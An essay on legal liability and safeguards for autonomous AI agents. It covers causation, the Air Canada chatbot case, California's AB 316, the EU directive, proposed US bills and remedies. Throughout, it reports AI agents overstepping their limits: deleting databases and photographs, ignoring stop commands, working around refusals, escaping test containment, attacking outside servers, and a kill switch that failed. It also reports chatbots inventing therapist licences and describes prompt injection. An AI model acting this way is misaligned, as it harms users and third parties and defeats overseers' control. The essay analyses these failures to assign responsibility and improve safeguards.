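A user's purpose does much to determine their responsibility when that purpose is harmful in itself, as in a cyberattack, but much less when it is harmless and the AI agent chooses the means. Someone who types "free some space" is responsible for the request, and perhaps for wording it carelessly, but did not choose to have the agent delete ten years of photographs.

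People can know what kinds of damage to expect from a loop even though nobody can list its steps in advance, and some people know far more than others. A developer may have read thousands of trajectories in which its model worked around a refusal, while a user may have read only the product's advertising. When a system runs in a loop, the company that trained the model therefore tends to be better able to foresee harm than the person who gave the task.

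When an AI system acts autonomously, people have to exercise control earlier. A chatbot's user sees a command before running it, but Cursor's agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, so anyone who wanted to prevent the deletion had to act beforehand. A stop button doesn't give the user control if the agent ignores it, as a Meta director found when OpenClaw kept deleting her email.

Profit is rarely a legal test by itself, but it helps explain why employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer hired and trained them carefully. The employer gains from the work, so it also bears the costs. When an AI agent does the work, the developer earns fees, the deployer saves wages and the user gets the task done. Profit is therefore a reason to make someone pay, but it doesn't help much in deciding who.

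### Whether an unforeseen choice breaks the chain of causation

To win damages, a victim usually has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Courts treat some later events as breaking the causal chain, and the standard example is a free and informed act by someone else. If a painter leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, the burglar is the main cause of the theft.

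A defendant can argue that the harm resulted from the AI agent's own decision. The developer built a useful tool, the user made a harmless request, and the agent then did something that neither of them chose or could have predicted. By this argument, the more an investigator finds that the agent decided for itself, the less responsible the developer and user are.

One reply is that a court that blames a burglar still has a person to hold liable, whereas blaming software leaves the victim with nothing. This is a policy reason for holding the developer liable, but it doesn't show that the developer caused the harm. The comparison with employees is a better reply. An employer may have to pay for harm caused by an employee's free choice, sometimes even one the employer had forbidden, so it would be odd if a program's choice protected a company when an employee's would not.

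Courts also tend not to excuse a defendant because of a later event that a neglected precaution was meant to prevent. A house-sitter who leaves the door unlocked cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. Similarly, a company that lets an agent use administrator rights without approval has a weak defense if it argues that the agent used them in a surprising way, because the approval step is meant to catch surprising uses.

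The reply that matters most for reasoning loops concerns what somebody has to foresee. Courts generally require that harm of that kind was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. Suppose that an agent could destroy a user's files by any of 200 different routes, that each has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given run, and that no run takes more than one of them. The chance of losing the files is

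$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{200} p_i = 200 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.02$$

Each route is so unlikely that nobody would plan for it, yet one run in fifty ends badly.

An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a well-known test of carelessness in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size $L$:

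$$B < PL$$

If the files are worth $5,000 to the user, the expected loss is $100 a run, far more than the cost of asking for one click before any deletion. The expected loss from any single route to deletion is only 50 cents. A defendant who argues that nobody could have foreseen the particular route is relying on that smaller figure, but the relevant figure is the $100 expected loss across all routes.

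The argument from autonomy still has some merit when the harm is of an unexpected kind. Someone who set a coding agent to work on open-source projects in early 2026 had good reason to expect bad code, but much less reason to expect a post attacking a volunteer's character. That excuse weakens as more cases become public, and it was always weaker for developers, who see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else does.

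### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a crude version of this argument in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death in 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, and the airline answered that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure.

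Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

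The tribunal then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, it found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate or misleading information, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on the information. The tribunal did not think visitors should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles.

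Lawyers often cite the case as proof that a company cannot blame its AI, but it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and the airline had barely made the argument that the tribunal rejected. The tribunal apparently had no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it, so it had no occasion to consider autonomy. The chatbot also only gave information, which a person then acted on.

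The reasoning in the Air Canada chatbot case applies fairly well to a company that deploys an agent, because an agent that sends email from a company's account is as much a part of its business as a page on its website. The requirement of negligence also applies, since Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly and limited its access could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and evidence that nobody would have expected the agent's action would then be relevant.

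### California's AB 316

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

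The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. This definition covers an agent, a chatbot and a fixed workflow that uses a model, so determining whether the ban applies does not require assessing how autonomous a system is.

Under AB 316, a victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defences, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

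The banned argument is close to the permitted ones. A developer cannot tell a jury that the agent acted by itself, but it can apparently argue that no careful developer would have expected any agent to act this way, and use the same trajectory as evidence. The permitted argument is about the developer's conduct, and a victim can answer it with earlier incidents, internal test results or the kind of calculation shown above. Baker Botts is right to call the ban narrow. It prevents a jury from treating autonomy as an excuse in itself, but courts will still hear plenty of evidence about what the agent decided.

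### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive counts software as a product, and one of its introductory paragraphs treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance notes.

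The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, a *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought this date forward by one day. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor. Products already on sale stay under the older rules, and courts may have to decide whether a major update to an older agent makes it a new product.

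A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, the effect of other products it connects to, and whether it can keep learning or gain new features after sale. A reasoning loop matters to this test mainly through its effect on what people expect. For example, a maker that advertises that its agent can work unsupervised overnight gives people reason to expect that it won't need supervision.

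Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence would leave a large gap for software, so the directive removes it where the product stays within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. Suppose a company sells a disk-cleaning agent in January 2027 and changes the agent's model in March, and the agent deletes a customer's photographs in April. The company can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe in January. It also faces liability if it knew of the problem in March and did not send a fix that safety required.

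Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. This could apply to a company that retrains a model and sells an agent built on it. The original model's developer may still be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. An investigator who has separated the model's outputs from the scaffold's changes will have much of the evidence about where the fault lay.

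The closest rule to an "unforeseeable choice" defence is that a maker is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is hard for developers to meet. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, not just on what the company knew, and it applies for as long as the product stays within the company's control. The developer must also show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, not just that the particular act was unforeseeable. Researchers have published many cases of agents that work around refusals, so a developer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered this tendency in its own agent.

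An outsider's act, such as a prompt injection, does not reduce a developer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. But the injured person's own fault can reduce that liability, which gives companies a reason to collect evidence of what users clicked.

Under the directive, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, with protection for trade secrets, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company may rebut either presumption. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that deleted its logs early may avoid the presumption for refusing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for technical complexity.

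Even so, the directive would not cover most of the incidents reported in the news. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for injury, property damage and loss of data not used professionally. Replit's customer lost a business database, and Moffatt lost money but no property or data. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim. A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and OpenAI could presumably argue this about a research model under test. These cases fall under national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

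The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after the recent incidents, including legislation to cover harm that occurs during testing, before a system goes on sale.

### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, but Eastland reports that legal experts doubt cybersecurity and product liability law are strong enough. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her it was unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

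The SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft and not law, would settle part of this. Three members of the House of Representatives, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a federal minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. The text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

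According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This nearly reverses the argument from autonomy. A developer that proved it never wanted the agent to attack Hugging Face would help establish a condition of its own liability, that the act was unintended. The scope of the law would then depend largely on whose intention counts. When a criminal uses a model to rob a hospital, the criminal intends the act but the developer does not. A law that made the developer pay for every such crime would cover much more than a law about agents that exceed their tasks.

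Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Republican Senator Josh Hawley's plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

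Hawley's division assigns responsibility according to control, which makes it fair in principle. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a victim would need evidence of what people at the company knew, and a company that never looked for problems might avoid liability more easily than one that tested carefully. At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Strict liability avoids that incentive not to test, and victims don't have to prove carelessness with records that the developer holds. The main objection is that a developer cannot control every tool and password that others give its model. Letting developers recover money from careless deployers would address much of that objection, as long as the deployers can pay.

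### The responsibility gap

A company can be legally required to pay for harm even if nobody is morally to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict or control everything it will do, so they are not responsible for some of its acts. The machine isn't responsible either, because it is not a moral agent. On this view, society has to either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

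Matthias's argument was about machines that keep learning while in use. Most current models do not change during a run, but a reasoning loop also makes an agent's actions hard to predict. If the argument works for learning machines, it should work for agents too.

The simplest reply is that someone can be responsible for a harm because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but chose to drink before driving. Likewise, a company that gives an unpredictable system access to the internet understands that decision, even if it can't predict what the system will do there. This reply covers most cases in which somebody skipped an available precaution. It is weaker when everyone took reasonable care and the risk was worth taking, because no earlier decision was blameworthy.

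Others reply that people and machines act together. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that when people supervise a machine and can change or stop it, the machine acts as a subordinate in a joint effort, and the people are responsible roughly as managers are. This comparison fits a developer that monitors its agents and retrains them after failures, but it is harder to apply to a user who gives an agent a one-sentence instruction and leaves it to run unsupervised.

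Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "responsibility" covers several things, any of which can be missing without the others: someone to blame, someone who can explain what happened, officials who answer to the public, and people who feel obliged to prevent harm. This is the most useful of the replies for investigators. Strict liability can provide compensation when no one is to blame, but it doesn't explain the act. Logs and replays can help investigators explain it, even when nobody deserves blame. On the evidence so far, harm often goes unexplained, but it seems rare for no one at all to be to blame.

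The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public attention focused far more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice and confusing information.

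After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and lapses of attention are predictable in such jobs.

Agents make it easy to repeat this pattern. The engineer whose access Kiro inherited and the user who clicks "allow all" after approving ten commands are both convenient people to blame. AB 316 may make the problem worse, since a defendant who cannot blame the machine can still blame the person operating it. An investigator can guard against this by recording what the operator could see, how long they had to react and whether an objection would have stopped the agent. Someone who had no real chance to prevent the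 harm should carry little of the blame, whatever their job title.

### The three disk-space set-ups in civil law

We can compare the chatbot, the fixed workflow and the agent using a case in which a user asks an AI system to free some disk space and loses their family photographs.

| Legal question | Chatbot | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a defendant in California blame the AI's autonomy? | No | No | No |
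| What could a careful company foresee? | Advice that deletes something valuable | Deletion of the wrong folder | Many kinds of damage, by routes nobody listed |
| Which precaution might have prevented the loss? | A warning beside the command | A check before the script deletes | An approval step, or no administrator rights |
| Was the user at fault? | Possibly, if they understood the command | Probably not | It depends on what they allowed |
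| Does the EU directive cover this kind of loss? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The finding on autonomy changes the middle three rows of the table. In a negligence claim, the court uses it to decide which precaution to examine and who was responsible for taking it. The finding also affects how the developer and the deployer split the damages.

How much the agent decides for itself makes no difference to the California ban or to the kinds of loss that the EU directive covers. If the deleted files had been used only for work, for example, the directive would cover none of the three cases. If the product was defective and destroyed the photographs, the user has a claim whether the agent mistook them for duplicates or recognised them and deleted them anyway, although that distinction matters a great deal for fixing the agent.

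A user who pastes in a command suggested by a chatbot has the weakest claim, because the user's own free act came between the advice and the loss. But most people cannot check a command full of abbreviations, and the *Moffatt* tribunal did not expect a customer to verify even a plain English sentence about fares.

### Criminal intent

For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind rather than just carelessness that caused harm, and they must meet a much higher standard of proof than in a civil case. The US federal hacking statute, for example, punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission. Ohm told the Senate hearing that the intent requirement, written for human perpetrators, could in some cases limit the use of hacking laws against the makers of AI agents.

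Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when a person directs an attack. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion intended to steal data and did not need to know which commands would achieve it. The law has long treated people who use someone innocent, such as a small child, to commit a crime as if they had acted themselves. Spain's data protection authority took a similar view when it described the agent in its first notified breach as an instrument. A finding that the agent chose 99% of the steps would therefore not help the attacker's defence.

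An agent's autonomy can affect the attacker's responsibility if the agent goes further than the attacker wanted. Suppose someone tells an agent to copy a hospital's files, and it also shuts down the computers that run the wards. The attacker intended the theft, but their guilt for the shutdown may depend on whether they instructed the agent to do it, expected it or ignored an obvious risk of it. Investigators would need the attacker's instructions and the agent's trajectory to settle that, and a victim's logs usually don't contain either.

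A developer whose agent exceeds its task is in a very different position. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents did write that the attack was outside their task's scope, which would be damning in an employee's email. Because a model is not an employee, its written reasoning does not establish what the company knew or intended. It is much better evidence that OpenAI's instructions were clear enough for the agents to understand.

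Recklessness is the more realistic charge in such cases, and it depends on what people at the company knew. The first time agents escape from a test, managers can say they did not expect it. If they run similar agents again with the same weak barriers, they have knowingly accepted the risk, and another attack would look much more like a crime even if the agents behaved the same way. Prosecutors would need to see internal warnings, incident reports and decisions about safeguards, because they could learn little about what managers knew from the agents' transcripts.

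Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want Congress to make the criminal law clearer. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their bill would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. In Roll Call's narrower account of Hawley's plan, criminal penalties would apply to companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes. Under that version, a developer whose agent attacked someone against the developer's wishes would face a civil claim for reckless design, and prison would remain a risk mainly for people who intended the attack.

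## How the finding changes the choice of safeguards

A company whose agent has caused harm needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy that works. If a script deletes the wrong folder, the company has to correct the script rather than retrain the model, but that correction won't stop a model from treating every refusal as an obstacle.

### Five diagnoses and their remedies

| Diagnosis | Remedy | In the disk-space example |
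|---|---|---|
| Wrong step in a fixed workflow | Correct the code | The script checks what a folder contains before deleting it |
| Misread request | Confirmation and undo | The user sees a list of files first and can recover them for a month |
| Prompt injection | Separate trusted from untrusted input | The scaffold marks text found in files as material to read, not instructions to follow |
| Excess permission | Narrow the access | The agent can delete only inside the cache folder |
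| Deliberate workaround | Change the training and limit deployment | The developer trains the model to stop at a refusal, and keeps it away from irreplaceable files until tests show that it does |

Correcting code is the most dependable of these remedies, because anyone can read the new steps and test them, but the correction has to reach every copy. Wang and colleagues describe an incident from the Carnegie Mellon corpus in which an agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds websites, wrote a login check backwards, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Although a model made the error, retraining it would not have fixed those applications, because the fault was by then in their code.

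Asking the user to confirm an action helps with a misread request only if the user can see what the agent is about to do. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A list of the folders to be removed might have prevented the loss, but a button marked "continue tidying" would not have.

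A way to undo an agent's actions has to be in place before it makes a mistake. When Google's Antigravity deleted a developer's drive, it used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so there was almost nothing to restore. Users cannot reverse some actions, however well they prepare. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and then reported that it could not put them back. Where undo is possible, users can restore files from a copy made before the run, which investigators also need to replay the incident.

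To counter prompt injection, the AEPD recommends strictly separating data from instructions, recording where each piece of content came from, and limiting what the agent's tools can do. The limits matter because a model may follow a planted instruction even when it is labeled as data.

Excess permission is usually found alongside another cause. Cursor's agent deleted a company's database using a token meant for managing internet domains, which also allowed it to destroy live data. A narrower token would have prevented the loss, whatever led the model to issue the command. A company can therefore narrow an agent's access without waiting for investigators to determine why the agent acted.

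### When a simple block is enough

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for model forensics largely because some remedies cost more than others. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to subvert oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive measures.

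This is convincing for the two cases it describes, but many agents fall between them. Mythos 5 was apparently only trying to finish its exercise, yet it changed its method after each setback, so it might have responded to a filter the same way. A confused agent might too. If it mistakes photographs for duplicates and one command is blocked, it may try another because it believes the user wants them deleted.

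Whether a block works therefore depends on what the agent does after a refusal, which investigators can only partly predict from what it knew about the harm. They can test this more directly by adding the block to a replay and counting how often the agent stops, asks for help or tries something else. The wording of the refusal may also matter, because "these are the only copies" corrects the confused agent's mistake and "permission denied" does not.

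Sometimes adding a sentence to the instructions is enough to fix the problem. The essay describes an experiment by Singh in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that rule when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deception, but it stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

If the act was deliberate, the company has options short of withdrawing the model. It can accept a less useful model in exchange for tighter control, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Sceptics doubt that a company racing its rivals would do either. The essay argues that a model that sabotages research also slows the company down, and that evidence of a real incident may persuade managers who were unmoved by theory.

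### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Companies usually have to choose before they are certain. Let $p$ be the probability that the act was deliberate. Suppose that a costly safeguard, such as retraining the model and restricting its use in the meantime, costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$, but only if the act was deliberate. The expected saving is $pL$, so the safeguard pays when

$$pL > C \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

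Suppose, with invented figures, that retraining costs $200,000 and would prevent a $1,000,000 loss if the act was deliberate. Retraining is then worth the cost if the chance that the act was deliberate is above 20%. At 30%, it saves an expected $300,000, but at 10% it saves only $100,000.

In this example, the company can also buy a simple block for $5,000, which prevents the loss only if the act was a mistake. Without the right remedy in place, the harm will happen once more.

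| Safeguard | Cost if it was a mistake | Cost if it was deliberate | Expected cost at a 30% chance of a deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Block only | $5,000 | $1,005,000 | $305,000 |
| Retraining only | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Both | $205,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 |

A company that takes a deliberate act for a mistake and installs only the block pays $1,005,000, when retraining would have cost $200,000. The opposite error can cost even more. If the company only retrains the model, the confused agent repeats its mistake and the company pays $1,200,000, when a $5,000 block would have prevented the repeat. If the company also installs the block, it wastes only the $200,000 spent on unnecessary retraining. The block is therefore worth installing under either diagnosis, and the company only has to decide whether to retrain the model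 as well.

The same model gives a limit on what an investigation is worth. If the company already has the block, and an investigation would reveal for certain whether the act was deliberate, its value is

$$V = \min\{(1-p)\,C,\; p\,(L-C)\}$$

The first term is the expected waste from unnecessary retraining that a company avoids if it would otherwise have retrained. The second is the expected loss that a company avoids if it would otherwise have relied on the block, minus the cost of preventing that loss.

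With the figures above, the investigation is worth up to $140,000 when the chance of a deliberate act is 30%, and up to $80,000 when it is 10%. The value peaks at $160,000 when the chance is at the 20% threshold. Real investigations are worth less because they can be wrong and because the agent may cause more harm while they continue.

Retraining may work only some of the time, which raises the threshold. If it prevents a repeat in half of deliberate cases, the company needs to be at least 40% sure the act was deliberate before it pays for retraining. But one act may also reveal a tendency that would cause many later losses, which lowers the threshold because more is at stake.

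The company that makes the decision also may not bear the loss. Wang and colleagues observe that one person often delegates a task, another is harmed and a third has to repair the damage. If a developer expects to bear only a quarter of the $1,000,000 loss, retraining at a 30% chance saves it an expected $75,000, so it won't spend $200,000 on retraining, even though the expected benefit to everyone is $300,000. Liability to third parties would reduce the gap between the developer's benefit and the total benefit.

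Real safeguards are expensive enough for these sums to matter. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

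### Safeguards that miss documented failures

Companies often respond to an incident by lowering the agent's autonomy, adding an approval step or testing the model on a safety benchmark. Wang and colleagues found failures in their corpus that each of these would miss.

Lower autonomy keeps the user involved, but this may not prevent harm if the system misleads the user. For example, chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and invented licence numbers in conversations where the user was present for every message.

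Lowering autonomy probably makes some failures rarer, even though all 12 of the study's failure modes also occurred at low autonomy. For example, a version of Operator that could only report prices could not have bought the eggs. The corpus cannot show whether failures are rarer at low autonomy, because it records failures but not the number of successful runs.

Approval steps fail in several ways. An agent may skip the step, or the designers may not have required approval for the operation that most needed it. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request that looked like routine administration, and the export required no approval. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check its actions, as Kiro did at Amazon. People who approve hundreds of harmless steps also tend to stop reading them.

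Safety benchmarks typically hold the user's role fixed and score the model's behaviour, often under attack or in high-stakes situations. In many of the incidents, the agent misread an ordinary request with no attacker involved, and the user could have caught the error if given a chance to check. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a particular product gives users that chance.

Months of trouble-free use can also make a system seem safer than it is. Systems keep permissions after the reasons for them have gone, and people supervise them less. For example, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private.

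Wang and colleagues want users to have controls between full delegation and switching the system off, so that they can limit what an agent will do, stop it while it works and reverse what it has done. Existing controls are often much cruder. When a German man's Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m., he could not stop it from his phone, and the police had to enter his flat and unplug it. When a tool at the design company Figma kept copying Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature.

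A limit also has to be more than an instruction, and withholding a permission gives a firmer guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". The replay of the UK test supports this, since an explicit ban stopped most but not all of Mythos 5's attacks.

The study also proposes testing whole deployments. Testers would vary the permissions and approval steps while keeping the model and task the same, and check whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each kind of failure. Incident databases would record whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could reverse the outcome and who bore the harm. The proposals are sensible, but Wang and colleagues based them on what users had lacked and did not test whether they reduce harm.

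### Spain's guidance and the Rule of 2

The AEPD published its guidance on 18 February 2026 for companies that use agents to process personal data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under the guidance, the company responsible should set an agent's degree of autonomy separately for each use of personal data. It should consider the context, purpose and risk to people's rights, base its choice on evidence, and document that choice. For example, the same agent might summarise news without supervision but need approval before it changes a customer's record.

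Such a document would be very useful after an incident because it would show how much autonomy the company intended and why, as recorded before any harm occurred. AEPD also wants companies to keep a tamper-protected record of responsibilities, decisions, designs and later changes. An investigator could compare this record with the logs to see where effective autonomy differed from the plan.

Several of AEPD's measures reduce how much the model decides. A company can write the main steps into code and let the agent work out only the details, as a law firm might do with the stages of a court case. It can also require approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends messages or makes payments. AEPD counts this as human supervision only if the person has the authority to change the outcome, relevant training, enough information and time (three seconds per approval is too little), and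 freedom from pressure to agree.

The guidance also includes a "Rule of 2", which originated in browser security in 2021 and which several authors, including Meta, have adapted for agents. It concerns three properties of an agent:

1. It processes input that nobody has checked, such as email from strangers.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can act automatically, for instance by sending a message or changing its long-term memory.

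An agent may have any two of these properties but never all three. If $u$, $s$ and $a$ each equal 1 when the agent has the corresponding property and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

$$u + s + a \le 2$$

The email agent that sent the payroll file to a stranger had all three. Its company could have complied by requiring a person to approve every outgoing message, by letting the agent read only verified messages, or by blocking its access to payroll data. Any of these measures would have made a planted instruction much less dangerous, even if the model had still obeyed it.

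AEPD presents the rule as a minimum and a starting point, because the rule was designed for cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires accurate data, no more access than the task needs, and limits on automated decisions about people. The rule is also much less useful for the other diagnoses. A disk-cleaning agent that reads only the user's own trusted files has access to private photographs and can act automatically, so it has two of the rule's properties and passes. It can still delete the photographs. An agent with no access to sensitive data can also pass and still harm strangers on the internet.

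### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies changed their practices after the incidents of summer 2026, though not every change was a response to those incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Much of Anthropic's security work had begun in April. The table therefore matches each change to the problem it would address, regardless of what prompted the change.

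| Change | Company | Diagnosis it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default in risky tests or training | Both | Excess permission |
| Fewer accounts with standing access to sensitive systems | Both | Excess permission |
| Prompts that state what is off limits | Anthropic | Misread request |
| Checks that test tasks are solvable | Anthropic | Deliberate workaround |
| Repair of training tasks that reward cheating | Anthropic | Deliberate workaround |
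| Alignment training at more stages | OpenAI | Deliberate workaround |
| Faster shutdown | OpenAI | Any of them |

The limits on internet access work without anyone knowing whether an agent attacks out of confusion or by design, because it can't attack a server it can't reach. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much better at finding holes in six months. Containment is still useful while companies work on the motivations, which they don't yet know how to change reliably.

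In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Under its new rules for prompts, the company asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new sentence remains a clear instruction even if someone has configured the test wrongly. The change was easy and sensible, but Anthropic's replays suggest that it would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5.

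Checking that tasks are solvable removes one reason for an agent to look for a workaround, and it would have helped with ExploitGym. But it doesn't change how an agent behaves when it meets an impossible task in ordinary work, so training has to change as well.

Anthropic tested whether flawed training tasks could produce this kind of behaviour. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

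Because the comparison includes the same model before and after the training, it is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such attacks. It is weaker evidence that rewarding cheating caused the summer's incidents, since the researchers deliberately concentrated flawed tasks that normal training tries to exclude. Anthropic suspects only a partial connection. Normal training did not exclude all of these tasks, however. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings.

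In July, before the larger pauses, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had also suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not predicted. During the suspension, the company used those failures to build new tests and changed the model's training to improve its alignment.

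OpenAI announced a two-week training pause in August over a different concern. It had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. A more capable model raises the possible loss, so an expensive safeguard can be worthwhile even if a deliberate attack is no more likely than before.

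By late September, OpenAI wanted the diagnosis of an incident to affect whether training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and the paper's guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents.

Faster shutdown became urgent after another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the "kill switch" failed. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that tracks and stops AI workloads. Training now runs offline, and the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*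 (日本時事新聞, 2026). Jobs also stop automatically if OpenAI detects that a model has reached the internet.

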